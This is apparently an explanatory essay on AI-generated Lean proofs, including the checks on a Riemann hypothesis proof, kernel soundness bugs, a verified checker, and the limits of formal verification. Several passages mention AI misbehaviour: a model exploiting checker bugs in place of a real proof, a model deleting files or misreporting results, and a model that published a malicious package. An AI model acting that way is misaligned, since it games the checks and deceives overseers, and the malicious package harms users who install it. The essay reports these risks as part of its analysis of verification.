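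Some formal statements take a minute to read, while others depend on thousands of lines of definitions. An AI system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups, but a reader needs about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions to understand its formal statement. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that people still need to check whether its statements match the papers. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs to help non-experts with such questions.

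### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a human-readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics with nearly 300,000 theorems.

The statement was unusually easy to trust. People had written a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. It fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

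*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the other checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Of these, nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. None of these checks required knowing how Claude had found the argument.

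### Bugs in the checker

Several checkers are better than one because the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda, another checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

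In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described something close to one. An OpenAI researcher using a specialised AI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Paulson's point still matters if someone is deliberately looking for bugs. If two checkers each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a false proof, both would accept it one time in 10,000. But an attacker can combine a known bug in each, as the Collatz proof did.

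Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a fault in how Lean handles text to make a nonsensical proof appear checked. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with a version of Lean that had this fault, but nanoda doesn't have the fault because it is a separate program written in another language.

Some people worry that a model might exploit such bugs instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent do this without being told to try.

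### A proof checker that Claude wrote and verified

The kernel bugs led Breitner to build con-leche, which is also a good example of AI-assisted software verification. Developers verify software by writing a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and proving that the program meets it for every input.

Breitner began working on the idea with Claude on July 30. The first design justified each step of each proof separately and was too slow, so Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks. By October 15, Lean was shipping with con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight threads.

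The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and other software that turn con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk of a bug there, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

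The specification also didn't require the checker to accept correct proofs, which users need it to do, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy the specification. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean met the specification, but when Sutherland tried them on the Riemann proof, both declined it because they didn't support one type of definition. A newer version of con-leche supported that type.

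### Correct code that lets the wrong person in

Ordinary software can fail in the same way, with worse results. Lean's website shows a verified binary search, a fast way to find a number in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. The theorem guarantees that if the list is in ascending order and the program reports that a number is absent from the range it searched, the number is not in that range.

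Suppose a company uses such a search to check whether an account is blocked, but keeps its list in the order in which it blocked the accounts:

12, 40, 35, 7, 58

Someone logs in with account 7. The program checks the middle entry, 35, and discards everything after it because 7 is smaller than 35. It doesn't find 7 in the remaining entries, 12 and 40, so it reports that the account isn't blocked and lets the person in. The program has met its specification, because the theorem covers only sorted lists.

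The company could have caught this by trying the program on its real list. A sample test is a weaker check of the program than a proof, but it can expose a mistake in the specification, so developers still need tests after a proof. The developers could also add a requirement to the specification that the list be sorted before each search. The program would then find account 7, but it would still let in a blocked user who had opened a new account, unless the specification covered that case too.

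### A true theorem and the conclusions people draw from it

A formal proof of a paper's theorem may use a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof established that the theorem was true, but the original proof was still wrong.

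Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They say the paper's argument needs the same scrutiny as any other, but they don't claim the paper is wrong.

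Even a correct theorem and a correct paper can leave the practical question open. In November 2026, Anthropic released four papers with Lean proofs about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices form the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices, and the computation it needs grows only quasi-polynomially, much more slowly than exponentially. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself lists where the Lean versions depart from the papers.

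A new attack can be faster than an old one on large enough problems and still be too slow to break today's keys. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³), where n is the size of the problem (these formulas are invented). At n = 1,024, the old attack needs 2^256 steps and the new one needs 2^1,000. At n = 16,384, the new attack is faster, with 2^2,744 steps against 2^4,096, but neither is feasible.

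The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones when used against current US standards. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. The review group expects improvements to the attack soon and doesn't know whether they will threaten systems in use. Lean checked only the theorems, so cryptographers have to judge the threat themselves.

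### Judgment and the next action

Much of the work people want from AI cannot be checked by formal proof. A program can check that an experiment ran to the end, but nobody has a formal definition of an experiment worth running or a conclusion worth reporting. METR and Epoch AI also found models weakest on these kinds of tasks. People can review the results, but their reviews take time and miss mistakes.

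A checked output is also poor evidence about what the model will do next, because the kernel checks only the text it is given. A model that has produced 100 valid proofs could still delete a file or misreport a result on the next task, since the proofs are a narrow sample of its behaviour.

An agent's actions are harder to check than proofs because some actions can't be undone. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, checking it afterwards would have been too late for the systems that had installed it. A developer could require approval before every such action, but would need to specify which actions are harmful in situations nobody has foreseen.

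Even checking a proof can involve this risk, since compiling Lean code can run other code inside it. Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox (an isolated environment) because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. For the Riemann proof, the checkers worked on an exported copy that malicious code in the original couldn't affect.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

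In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to treating famous problems as a benchmark for AI. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that the goal is understanding, for which solutions are only a proxy, and that AI companies' race to produce solutions harms mathematics.

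Other mathematicians put more weight on reliable results. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard is extremely excited about the field's future but recognises that many colleagues are upset and may be grieving for something they loved. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are also optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

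An engineer who only needs a theorem to be true can use it without understanding the proof. But with the lattice results, cryptographers need to understand why the attack works to judge whether someone could make it fast enough to matter, and a certificate from Lean doesn't help them judge that.

Mathematicians are also starting to use Lean proofs as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way others can follow, according to a post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. For the Riemann hypothesis, Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years.

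Mathematicians studying a formal proof have a better starting point than people studying the network that produced it, because each line has an exact meaning and they can check any step against the definitions. They can also look for a shorter version, as researchers did when they pruned an AI-generated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The same proportional reduction would still leave almost seven million lines for the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who understood them all would know why the hypothesis is true but not how Claude found the proof.
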